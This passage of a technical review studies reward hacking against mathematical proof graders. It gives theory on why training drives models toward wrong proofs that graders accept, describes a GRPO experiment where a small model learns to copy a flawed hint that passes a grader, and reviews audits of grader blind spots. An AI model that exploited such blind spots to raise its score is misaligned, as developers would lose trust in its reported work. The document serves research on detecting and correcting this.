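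Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets hack bias. It is never negative, and it is proportional to q because wrong proofs that pass the grader contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of all passed proofs. If q grows while the gradients stay the same, hack bias grows too, which favours further growth in q.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the parameter changes that favour sound proofs over rejected attempts also favour accepted errors over sound proofs. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is always even, and most rejected attempts end without a conclusion. Training then teaches the generator to state a conclusion. This may help example-checking proofs even more than sound ones, since it is easy to check a few cases and declare a pattern. If most rejected attempts instead check a single case and stop, moving away from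 them also moves the generator away from example-checking, and the leakage is negative.

Negative leakage holds back accepted errors until q exceeds a threshold, −leakage/|s_H − s_G|². Moya and colleagues simulated a system with eight prompts, each with 48 possible responses. The threshold started at 25%. When accepted errors initially made up 10% of accepted responses, the pass rate and correctness rose together. When they initially made up 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

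The researchers then kept the initial share at 30% and changed only the rejected responses. When these resembled the accepted errors more closely, the threshold rose to 75% and correctness kept improving. Making them resemble the correct responses instead turned leakage positive, and correctness soon began to fall. The outcome of training therefore depends on what the generator's failed attempts look like as well as on the grader's false positive rate.

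When blind-spot proofs are rare, q is close to zero and there is almost no hack bias, so whether they spread depends on leakage. In the simplest case, the generator has one parameter for each of the three groups, and the equation reduces to dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G). The more common kind of accepted proof then gains on the other, which agrees with the winner-take-all result. But a language model uses the same parameters for many kinds of proof on many problems, so a habit rewarded on one problem can spread to others where it was rare.

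### When the score rises and soundness falls

A growing share of accepted errors is not yet over-optimisation. Since p_G = p(1 − q), the probability of a sound proof changes at the rate

dp_G/dt = (1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt.

The first term is the gain in soundness from the rising pass rate, and the second is the loss in soundness as wrong proofs make up a larger share of passes. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls during some stretch of training if and only if this loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

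In the earlier table of invented figures for the n² + n task, wrong proofs grow from 17% to 24% to 63% of the proofs the grader passes. The gain in sound proofs exceeds the loss in the first stage of training but not in the second, so sound proofs become more common and then rarer.

### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone can't guarantee that a developer will spot the turn, even if they contain every problem, proof, verdict, parameter and gradient. Imagine two runs with the same starting point, random choices and grader verdicts, where every accepted proof is sound in the first run but some are wrong in the second. Each training step depends only on the verdicts and the random choices, not on whether the proofs are sound, so the two runs produce identical logs. An alarm based only on the logs must therefore sound in both runs or in neither.

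Knowing that the grader accepted some wrong proofs is not enough to identify them. Any labelling of the accepted proofs as sound or wrong is consistent with the same logs as the labelling that reverses every label, so a guess about a particular proof is right under only one of the two labellings.

By the same swap, no rule that adjusts training using only the logs can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer and sound proofs don't. Swapping the labels leaves the logs unchanged, so the rule makes the same adjustment under both labellings. To work under both, that adjustment would have to make one group of proofs rarer under the first labelling but not under the second, which is impossible.

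A KL penalty is such a rule, because it depends on the generator and its starting point but not on which proofs are sound. It does limit how much the probability of an accepted error can change. For gradient flow from the original generator, Moya and colleagues show that the KL divergence K stays below (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial pass rate, and that this probability changes by at most √(K/2). With an initial pass rate of 20%, these bounds guarantee a change of at most ten percentage points only if β is at least about 40. At β = 40, training to the optimum raises the pass rate only to 20.4%. A smaller β may work well in practice, but these bounds do not guarantee it.

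These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible labelling. A monitor may still succeed on a particular task if it uses other knowledge. For example, a mathematician who reads the logged proofs knows that four examples don't prove a claim about every n, which rules out many labellings.

### Correcting training with audits

An audit shows whether an accepted proof is sound. The simplest way to use audits is to subtract from each training step a multiple of the gradient that increases the probability of the unsound proofs they find. Because the model generates sound and unsound proofs with the same parameters, this can also make sound proofs less likely.

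Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along g, the direction that raises the pass rate. The correction then has no immediate effect on the pass rate, so any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to sound proofs. If it is strong enough to outweigh the pressure that training exerts towards accepted errors, these become rarer while sound proofs become commoner. Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on the share q over time:

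q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt)·q(0) + (D/4λκ)·(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on accepted errors, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards them. The effect of the initial share fades, and a stronger correction lowers the level at which the share can settle.

The proof assumes that audits cover every accepted error the generator writes, and that the correction stays effective throughout. Partial coverage can be enough if suppressing the audited errors also suppresses the others, which seems plausible for a general habit such as example-checking but less so for unrelated slips. A developer can also audit accepted proofs at random and weight each error found by one divided by the probability of an audit. This correction is right on average, but noisy when audits are rare.

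The theory also simplifies training by assuming that the grader and the set of problems never change and that each step uses the exact gradient. GRPO instead estimates the gradient from a few samples and rescales the scores within each group. The theory further assumes that the grader never rejects a sound proof. If it does reject some, training can make those proofs rarer, and the total share of sound proofs can then fall even as accepted wrong proofs become less common.

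### A language model that copies a flawed hint

To test the theory on a small language model, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt. A correct answer has all 12 digits right, but the grader checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint that ends with the correct pair but has at least one error before it, so an answer copied from the hint always passes the grader despite being wrong.

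The model first learned from a mixture of correct solutions, answers with a wrong final digit, and copied hints. It then went through 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, producing 320 responses in all. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training method | Accepted responses audited | Grader accepts | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | none | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Plain GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
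| With projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With simple correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| With simple correction | half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| With simple correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Plain GRPO almost eliminated correct answers while the grader's acceptance rate approached 100%. This happened in all five runs and in another five with a different starting mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by only two percentage points.

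The projection, which keeps the correction from affecting the pass rate, sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Under full audits, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The task makes the failure easier to produce and to fix than it would be with proofs. Every prompt contains the exploit, and the researchers had taught the model to use it, so before GRPO began, 39.1% of its responses were already wrong but accepted. A short program can also audit a digit string perfectly, whereas auditing a proof takes expert time and experts sometimes disagree. Rare errors would be harder to catch. If one accepted proof in 200 were wrong, 72 random audits would have about a 30% chance of finding an error, though that chance would rise if training made errors more common.

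### Training compared with best-of-n

With a pass-or-fail grader, the accuracy of best-of-n levels off as n grows. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that keeping only accepted outputs multiplies the odds of correctness by the pass rate of correct outputs divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. In the running example, this raises the odds from 1:4 to 200:1. The KL-penalised optimum approaches the same odds as β goes to zero.

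With scores of 0.9 and 1.0, selection produces only blind-spot proofs in the limit as n grows, and penalised training does the same as β shrinks. In both cases the KL divergence from the original generator approaches log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If training only reweighted the original generator's proofs, best-of-n with enough samples would therefore show which proofs training would come to favour.

The number of samples needed can be impractical, however. Suppose a second blind spot accounts for one proof in a million and also scores 1.0. Best-of-10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a proof. But if this blind spot were the generator's only one, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.005 would consist almost entirely of these proofs, because the formula multiplies their ratio to sound proofs by e^20, or about 485 million.

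An actual training run may never get that far, because it can reinforce only what it samples. In the model of Rad and colleagues, which treats each problem separately, training can't create a mode whose initial probability is zero. But a language model learns from many problems at once, so if a style of argument earns high scores on easy problems, training can make it a thousand times more likely on a hard problem where the original generator almost never used it. Best-of-n on the original generator would miss this, because all its samples come from the generator as it was before training.

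Best-of-n is therefore useful as a warning. Any high-scoring wrong proofs it finds reveal grader errors that training might exploit, although training can also make such proofs rarer, as in the models with tied scores. If it finds none, that gives an upper bound on how often the original generator writes them, but not on how often the trained one will.

Predicting how training will unfold may require data from actual training runs. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts when a coding model will start to exploit its reward, with a median error of 11.3% in the predicted onset. To forecast new runs, the method first has to learn from a small number of completed reinforcement learning runs.

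## Audits of proof graders against human experts

The mathematical models above take a grader's errors as given. To measure those errors, researchers have experts and the grader mark the same fixed set of proofs, then compare the marks. Such an audit shows how often the grader passes wrong proofs, and sometimes which kinds.

### ProofBench and the errors of a strong grader

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, which several later audits reuse. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each wrote one proof per problem, 435 in total. Experts with Putnam-level or national olympiad experience marked each proof from 0 to 7. They used a marking scheme for each problem but could credit valid methods it didn't cover.

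For 41% of the proofs, more than one expert gave a mark, and these marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts settled larger disagreements by discussion. The marks aren't fully independent of language models, because Gemini wrote the marking schemes and the experts could consult an AI-generated judgement of each proof.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) counts a score of six points or more as a pass. By that standard, only 94 of the 435 proofs pass.

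ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues found, takes the median of five o3 runs that are given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its marks differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It marks 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low, so its average mark is almost exactly right. To find out what goes wrong, the researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more.

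Some over-credited proofs follow the structure of the marking scheme, with the expected sections, lemmas and final condition, but their central claim is false. One o3 proof contains several correct manipulations but also an incorrect rewriting of a key condition, followed by the claim that a whole range of values always satisfies the constraint.

Other proofs use sophisticated methods but rely on a claim that is false or unverified. For one problem, Gemini built an argument with a height function but never verified that certain paths don't cross, which the proof requires. ProofGrader tends to reward the framework and technical vocabulary without checking such conditions.

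ProofGrader also treats fatal gaps as minor ones. One R1 proof depends on the claim that a function is never negative, but the function takes negative values, so the proof fails. The grader often marks this kind of error as a missing justification and gives partial credit.

A grader without a reference solution or marking scheme can greatly overrate a flawed proof. On one Putnam problem, o3 without either aid gave a proof 7 out of 7 and called it "essentially correct". With both, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof 1. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs whose scores with and without the aids differed most, and 16 of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

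These habits could become blind spots. Like example-checking, imitating a marking scheme's structure or adding technical vocabulary works on almost any problem.

Under-crediting has different causes. R1 sometimes starts with a wrong approach, abandons it and then gives a correct proof. The experts marked the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned attempt. ProofGrader sometimes deducts points twice for one flaw, or rejects a long chain of steps because of a mislabelled point in a diagram.

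### Graders marking their own family's proofs

If a grader gives proofs by its own model family higher marks than it should, a developer who uses one model to both write and grade proofs will get inflated scores. Ma and colleagues tested three graders for this bias, each using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how far the average mark was above or below the experts', in points out of seven.

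| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini and R1 over-scored their own proofs most, while o3 under-scored its own. But all three graded Gemini's proofs more leniently than o3's, by about 0.7 points for o3 and R1 and 1.5 points for Gemini. Roughly half of Gemini's apparent bias towards its own proofs may therefore reflect something in them that also raises other graders' scores. R1 graded Gemini's proofs almost as leniently as its own.

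*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a regression to separate self-preference from proof quality and each grader's general strictness. The remaining effect of the grader and generator belonging to the same model family was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grayzel found a small difference in the direction of self-preference. For each of the three ProofBench generators, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed fewer proofs than the experts did, but the shortfall was 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini and 6.9 for o3. The sample is too small to rule out chance.

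The evidence for a general self-preference is therefore weak. A grader could still share mistakes with a generator from the same family without favouring its proofs on average. For example, it may fail to catch a false lemma that the generator also failed to catch. ProofGrader, which runs on o3, was off by more than one point on 28.9% of o3's proofs, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two generators.

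### Prompts, style and validity

The same model can be a lenient or a strict grader depending on its prompt. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA measured this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), using precision (the share of passed proofs that are sound) and recall (the share of sound proofs that pass). They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade 204 competition proofs, few of them correct, and took the majority of five verdicts on each.

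The researchers tested the grader with a general prompt for checking reasoning, a prompt from the Open Proof Corpus (a set of more than 3,000 proofs with human verdicts), and a prompt from Huang and Yang's refinement loop. They then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to reproduce the verdicts in the corpus, and tested it again.

| Prompt | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs | Precision on final answers | Recall on final answers |
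|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18% | 99.9% | 58% | 75% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 23% | almost 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Huang and Yang | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Open Proof Corpus, after training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Huang and Yang, after training | 50% | 96% | 66% | 23% |

With the general prompt, more than 80% of the proofs the grader passed were wrong. Huang and Yang's prompt tripled the precision but made the grader reject 13% of the sound proofs. After training, the two proof-specific prompts gave similar results, and the precision of the one from the corpus had more than doubled.

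The last two columns show whether training made the grader better at mathematics. They come from solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem, so passing solutions at random would give a precision of about 50%. Training raised precision by only one or two percentage points, which is within the noise, so the grader was not noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the corpus prompt, it did become much stricter, passing 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67% before training.

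The NVIDIA researchers suggest that the grader had learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and to adjust its pass rate. From this they conclude that current models often reward "stylistic or procedural correctness" over validity. The experiment supports that reading but doesn't prove it. Some of the extra rejections may have been deserved, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. More than a third of the solutions the trained grader passed had wrong answers, and those passes are harder to justify.

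A grader can also score well on a test set by relying on style. Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA wrote a rule that rejects every proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof containing three hyphens in a row, and rejects the rest. On 292 test proofs from the corpus, the rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because language models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, put hyphens between sections. A small neural network given only a numerical summary of each text reached 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

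This shows that a grader could score well on such a test without following the mathematics, and a generator optimised against that grader would only need to learn the formatting it rewards. Language models may not use the same cues when they grade, however.

### False positive rates on university mathematics

ProofBench covers competition problems, and its generators date from 2025. Two audits from 2026 use university mathematics and newer graders.

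QEDBench compares proof graders with human experts, using 272 problems in ten subjects. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Gonzalez and colleagues then ran seven graders on the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best across subjects, passed 38.0%.

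The set-up may have made some graders perform worse than they could. Each had to give its mark before explaining it, which leaves a model without built-in reasoning little chance to work through the proof first.

The errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 harsher than the experts, who accepted routine steps without the full detail that the graders required. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure where experts deducted points for a missing assumption or a broken chain of logic. For example, one generated proof about arbitrary graphs assumed that the graph was finite so that its induction would end.

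Marks from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick correlated weakly with how densely a proof used LaTeX typesetting. The correlations were about 0.16, which explains less than 3% of the variation. Marks from GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such correlation. Miranda (2026) responds to QEDBench in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, arguing that Lean should check proofs and graders should judge only whether the formal statement is the intended one.

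The second audit, in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests models available in July 2026 as graders. Experts with PhD-level training checked its 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems from beginning to end. The models saw only the problem and the proof.

| Grader | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
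| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.5 passed a smaller share of the wrong proofs than any other grader, but it still passed more than a quarter of them. Kong and colleagues analysed 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 had passed. Of these, 66% contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments or false claims. Another 22% had structural errors, meaning that the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps. The proportions were similar for a much weaker grader, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which passed 251 wrong proofs. These percentages don't show which kind of error is hardest to catch, because they don't account for how common each kind was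 among all the wrong proofs.

GPT-5.5's mistakes in the other direction were almost all due to excessive strictness. It treated conventional omissions and harmless notation as serious faults.

A grader can also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required the grader's analysis to agree with the experts', the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 handled correctly fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. In refinement loops, a mistaken comment may lead the generator to rewrite a sound step.

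A model that writes good proofs may still fail to reject wrong ones. On 31 doctoral-level problems used for both tasks, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. It was among the three best at writing proofs for these problems, but accepted most of the wrong proofs in the full set.

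### The same grader on different proofs

A grader's false positive rate depends on which proofs it marks and what aids it has. Grayzel also tested gpt-oss-120b, using IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-marked proofs of 30 olympiad problems, and gave it a reference solution each time. The published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 18%, compared with 61% in the table above. The reference solution may explain part of the gap, and so may the choice of proofs, since Kong and colleagues deliberately kept those that were hard to judge.

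The errors that graders accept also vary in seriousness. Grayzel examined the 45 wrong proofs that three inexpensive graders all passed. Experts had given 32 of them 4 or 5 points out of 7, but the graders were told to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to mark a nearly complete proof up to 6 or down to 1. GPT-5.5 re-marked 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier marks and agreed with the graders on 10. Many of these disputes were about a technical judgement, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proof.

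A false positive in such an audit may therefore be a near miss or a debatable verdict. Giving too much credit to a proof whose central claim is false, as happened with some ProofBench proofs, is a more serious error, but all of these count equally in the false positive rate.

### Accuracy and usefulness under optimisation

Audits usually emphasise accuracy, the share of proofs on which the grader agrees with the experts. Accuracy can be a poor guide to how the grader will perform in a system that searches for proofs.

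In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared three graders, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench. The first was ProofAutoGrader, the benchmark's own grader, which had a reference solution. The second was Momus, which they designed to be strict and ran without one. The third was Momus with three attempted solutions from their own proof-writing system.

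| Grader | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader | 59.4% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Momus with attempted solutions | 49.8% | 26.9% | 8.8% |
| Momus | 28.1% | 17.2% | 26.1% |

Momus is by far the least accurate of the three, yet Dang and colleagues report that it worked better inside their system than the version with attempted solutions. They didn't make the same comparison with ProofAutoGrader, which needs a reference solution that a system working on a new problem wouldn't have. However, they expect ProofAutoGrader's higher false positive rate to do harm.

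Part of the explanation is that accuracy here means placing each proof in the correct one of four bands: 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7. Momus loses many percentage points by confusing the two lowest bands, although a proof in either should fail. If those bands count as one, its accuracy rises to 53.7% and ProofAutoGrader's to 73.5%. The error rates imply that Momus agrees with the experts about 80% of the time on whether a proof deserves at least six points, and ProofAutoGrader about 77%.

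The two kinds of error also have different consequences. When the grader rejects a sound proof, the system writes another, which may be better, whereas the system stops searching and submits a wrong proof if the grader accepts it.

Suppose the system writes five wrong proofs of a hard problem and the grader's errors are independent. ProofAutoGrader would pass at least one of the proofs 85% of the time, and Momus 61%. If the system instead writes two sound proofs, Momus would reject both only 7% of the time. These figures simplify the system, which accepts a proof only after three perfect marks, but they show why a stricter grader can be better even though it rejects some sound proofs.

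Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of proofs as well. Grayzel notes that a program that fails every proof in IMO-GradingBench matches the experts' verdicts 65.9% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA asked GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs, all with critical errors, of two hard USAMO problems. It passed seven, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it passed was wrong. Neither providing a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts eliminated false passes.

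Matching the experts' pass rate doesn't make a grader accurate either. In QEDBench, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' rate, passing 72.2% of proofs to their 67.7%. The rates were close because DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed, which offset most of the wrong proofs it accepted.

The false positive rate is more informative than any of these totals, especially alongside the false negative rate. But it is an average over the wrong proofs in the test set, so it can be low even if the grader regularly accepts a rare type of wrong proof.

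### Proofs written without the grader's influence

Audits can miss a grader's blind spots because they mostly use proofs that nobody optimised against that grader. The generators in ProofBench and QEDBench answered a standard prompt. The 48 proofs that GPT-5 graded came from systems that choose among many candidates, but gpt-oss-120b made the choice, so the search could not target GPT-5's particular weaknesses.

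The difficult proofs in the audit by Kong and colleagues don't fill this gap. The researchers had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each candidate several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. This removes easy cases, but it would also remove wrong proofs that the model passed every time because of a blind spot, so the audit may understate that model's most consistent errors.

A grader's error also depends on which model wrote the proofs. When Ma and colleagues tested ProofGrader on proofs by two small models, its average error fell from 0.93 points to 0.43, because about 70% of the proofs deserved no points and were easy to grade. Training could have the opposite effect by making convincing wrong proofs more common.

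Rare errors may not appear in an audit. ProofBench has only 341 proofs below the six-point pass mark, so probably none of them would trigger a blind spot as rare as the one in the earlier best-of-n example, which covered one wrong proof in 800.

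## Best-of-n experiments on mathematical problems

An audit gives every proof in its test set equal weight, but a working system submits the proofs with the highest grader scores, so those matter far more than the rest. Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to measure how good they are, because it doesn't require training the generator. Researchers can plot the true quality of the selected proofs against n and see whether it eventually falls as n increases.

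### One pool of marked proofs

A single pool of marked proofs is enough to draw the whole curve:

1. The generator writes N proofs of each problem.
2. Experts mark every proof, and the grader scores every proof.
3. For each n up to N, a program draws many random subsets of n proofs and finds the proof with the highest grader score in each.
4. The program averages the expert marks of those proofs over all subsets and problems.

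Running step 3 with the expert marks instead of the grader scores gives the human oracle, which is the best result any selector could achieve. The average mark of the whole pool is the expected result of choosing at random.

If the grader scores each proof separately and no scores are tied, step 3 doesn't need random draws. Best-of-n selects the grader's k-th ranked proof when the subset contains that proof and none of the k − 1 above it. The probability is

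C(N − k, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 16 and n = 4, best-of-n selects the top-ranked proof 25% of the time, the second 20% and the third 16%. At n = 16 it always selects the top-ranked one. The last point of the curve therefore depends on one proof per problem, which makes it the least certain point as well as the one with the strongest selection.

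### School problems with known answers

The first best-of-n curve for mathematics predates proof graders. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and a grader with 6 billion parameters. To train the grader, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and used the grader to pick one. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and fell beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds solutions that fool the grader.

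Their other results fit this explanation. A large generator with a small grader did much better than a small generator with a large grader, which led them to suspect that the grader often relied on coarse cues. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer also helped. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. Voting makes the result depend less on a single extreme score, but it requires final answers, which many proof problems lack.

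*From Curiosity to Caution* found a larger fall with a newer but small generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a general-purpose preference grader. GSM8K accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. In one problem, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah. Among 1,000 responses, one of those the grader scored highest was a long, orderly solution that halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's.

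The researchers also tested a remedy in the same experiments. They trained a small network to predict the grader's internal representation of typical solutions, and lowered a solution's score when the prediction was poor, since that suggests an unusual solution. This raised GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1%. On MATH-500, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the grader's score, so the score was making selection worse. Penalising unusual text is riskier with proofs, because the only sound proof in a batch may use an unusual method.

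In both studies, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. This makes it practical to use hundreds of samples, but the curves don't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

### Sixteen expert-marked proofs per problem

Ma and colleagues ran the experiment on actual proofs. They took 29 competition problems from 2025 and had o3 write 16 proofs for each. Three experts together marked all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. Half of the proofs for each problem got marks from two experts. The researchers then drew random subsets from each set of 16, as described above. All the selectors they compared also ran on o3.

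| Selector at n = 16 | Average expert mark | Share of oracle's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail grader | 2.48 | 54% |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 | 90% |
| Human oracle | 4.62 | 100% |

ProofGrader's curve stayed close to the oracle's and kept rising up to n = 16, so there was no sign of over-optimisation. A single run did worse than the median of five, a run without the marking scheme did worse still, and a run with neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution did worst. ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the experts, an advantage that is unavailable on new problems.

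The gap between ProofGrader and the oracle is 0.48 points per problem, or 14 points in total. ProofGrader could lose that many points by choosing a worthless proof over a perfect one on two problems. The oracle's mark is probably slightly too high, because picking the highest expert mark favours proofs that the experts overrated.

Ma and colleagues also tested selectors that compare proofs in pairs. In a full tournament, the model compares every pair and the proof with the most wins is selected. This takes 120 comparisons for 16 proofs, whereas a knockout takes 15. ProofGrader, which needs 80 runs for 16 proofs, beat all of these selectors at every n. Some of them seemed to decline at larger n, although the full tournament looked as if it might still improve beyond 16. A blind spot affecting one proof in a thousand can't explain a decline over so few samples. With 29 problems, the decline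 could also be chance.

### Grading errors and lost ranking

The pass-or-fail grader's 2.48 is low partly because such a grader can't rank the proofs it passes or the ones it rejects, so the whole shortfall can't be taken as evidence that o3 had found ways to fool it. Suppose the best of 16 proofs deserves five points and the others deserve none. A perfect pass-or-fail grader with a pass mark of six rejects all 16, and a random choice among them earns 0.3 points on average, whereas a perfect 0-to-7 grader picks the best proof and earns five.

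Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA, who reused the experiment's 464 proofs, report that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth at least six points. Those 14 problems could contribute at most 98 of the oracle's 134 points. At least 36 points therefore came from choosing the best of several failed proofs, which a pass-or-fail grader can do only by luck.

Wrong verdicts, as well as lost ranking, contributed to the shortfall. A perfect pass-or-fail grader would have picked a proof worth at least six points on each of the 14 problems, for a total of at least 84 points, or an average of at least 2.90 across all problems. The actual grader averaged 2.48, so wrong verdicts must account for at least 0.42 points of its 2.14-point gap to the oracle. The average doesn't show how many of these verdicts accepted flawed proofs and how many rejected sound ones.

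Averaging repeated pass-or-fail verdicts restores much of the ranking that a single verdict loses. A proof that passes 20 of 32 times, for example, ranks above one that passes 12. Mahdavi and colleagues used 32 verdicts per proof, with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B as graders. They tested the graders on the proofs from Ma and colleagues and on eight o4-mini proofs for each of 60 other problems. With this averaging, 0-to-7 grading was no longer consistently better than pass-or-fail grading at finding correct proofs. The proofs it selected still earned higher average marks, which Mahdavi and colleagues attribute to 0-to-7 grading being better at finding the best incorrect proof.

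Neither grading nor full tournaments was clearly better overall, since the better method varied with the model and the set of problems. Reference solutions and marking schemes did not improve selection, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. These results conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, but the graders were different and the samples were small. In a set of 29 problems, one problem changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

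Grading 256 proofs 32 times each takes 8,192 runs, and a full tournament takes 32,640 comparisons. Mahdavi and colleagues needed only 752 runs because they used a knockout to reduce the 256 proofs to 16, then graded each survivor 32 times. On a USAMO problem at the edge of gpt-oss-120b's ability, this procedure selected a correct proof half the time, whereas a baseline without the extra computation never did. This result shows that a large batch can be worth the extra computation, but a single problem is not enough to establish where over-optimisation begins.

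### Thousands of samples with an automatic check

Experts are unlikely to mark thousands of proofs per problem. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reached larger values of n by replacing proofs with tiny computer programs whose true quality a computer can check. Each of their 60 tasks has a hidden program made of four operations on whole numbers, each chosen from add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. A candidate program's true reward is the fraction of eight test inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's.

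The learned grader scores a program without running it, using a linear formula based on the program's length and on how often each operation and each adjacent pair of operations occurs. For each task, the researchers fitted this formula to 1,000 random programs with known rewards. They then compared best-of-n selection by the formula with selection by running the programs.

A random program had an average reward of 0.079. Selection by execution raised the reward steadily, to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With selection by the learned grader, the reward peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.104, while the grader's own score continued to rise. The grader had lost nearly all its value, but its picks were still slightly better than random, so Reddy M and Karmakar overstate the result when they describe it as selection pressure inverting the grader.

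The task is highly artificial, with no proofs, no language model, and a grader that can't follow what a program does. It shows that a fixed grader can produce the full rise and fall, but the turning point at 512 has no bearing on proof graders.

The researchers' larger replication, with ten operations, about ten billion possible programs and 120 tasks, also limits the result. They had predicted that the simple grader would collapse again, but it didn't. Its selected reward was 0.191 at n = 256 and 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference well within chance. With a stronger grader, built from decision trees, selected reward kept rising, from 0.056 at n = 1 to 0.357 at n = 4,096. A better grader can therefore delay the decline in selected reward beyond any n that a developer would use, or perhaps prevent it.

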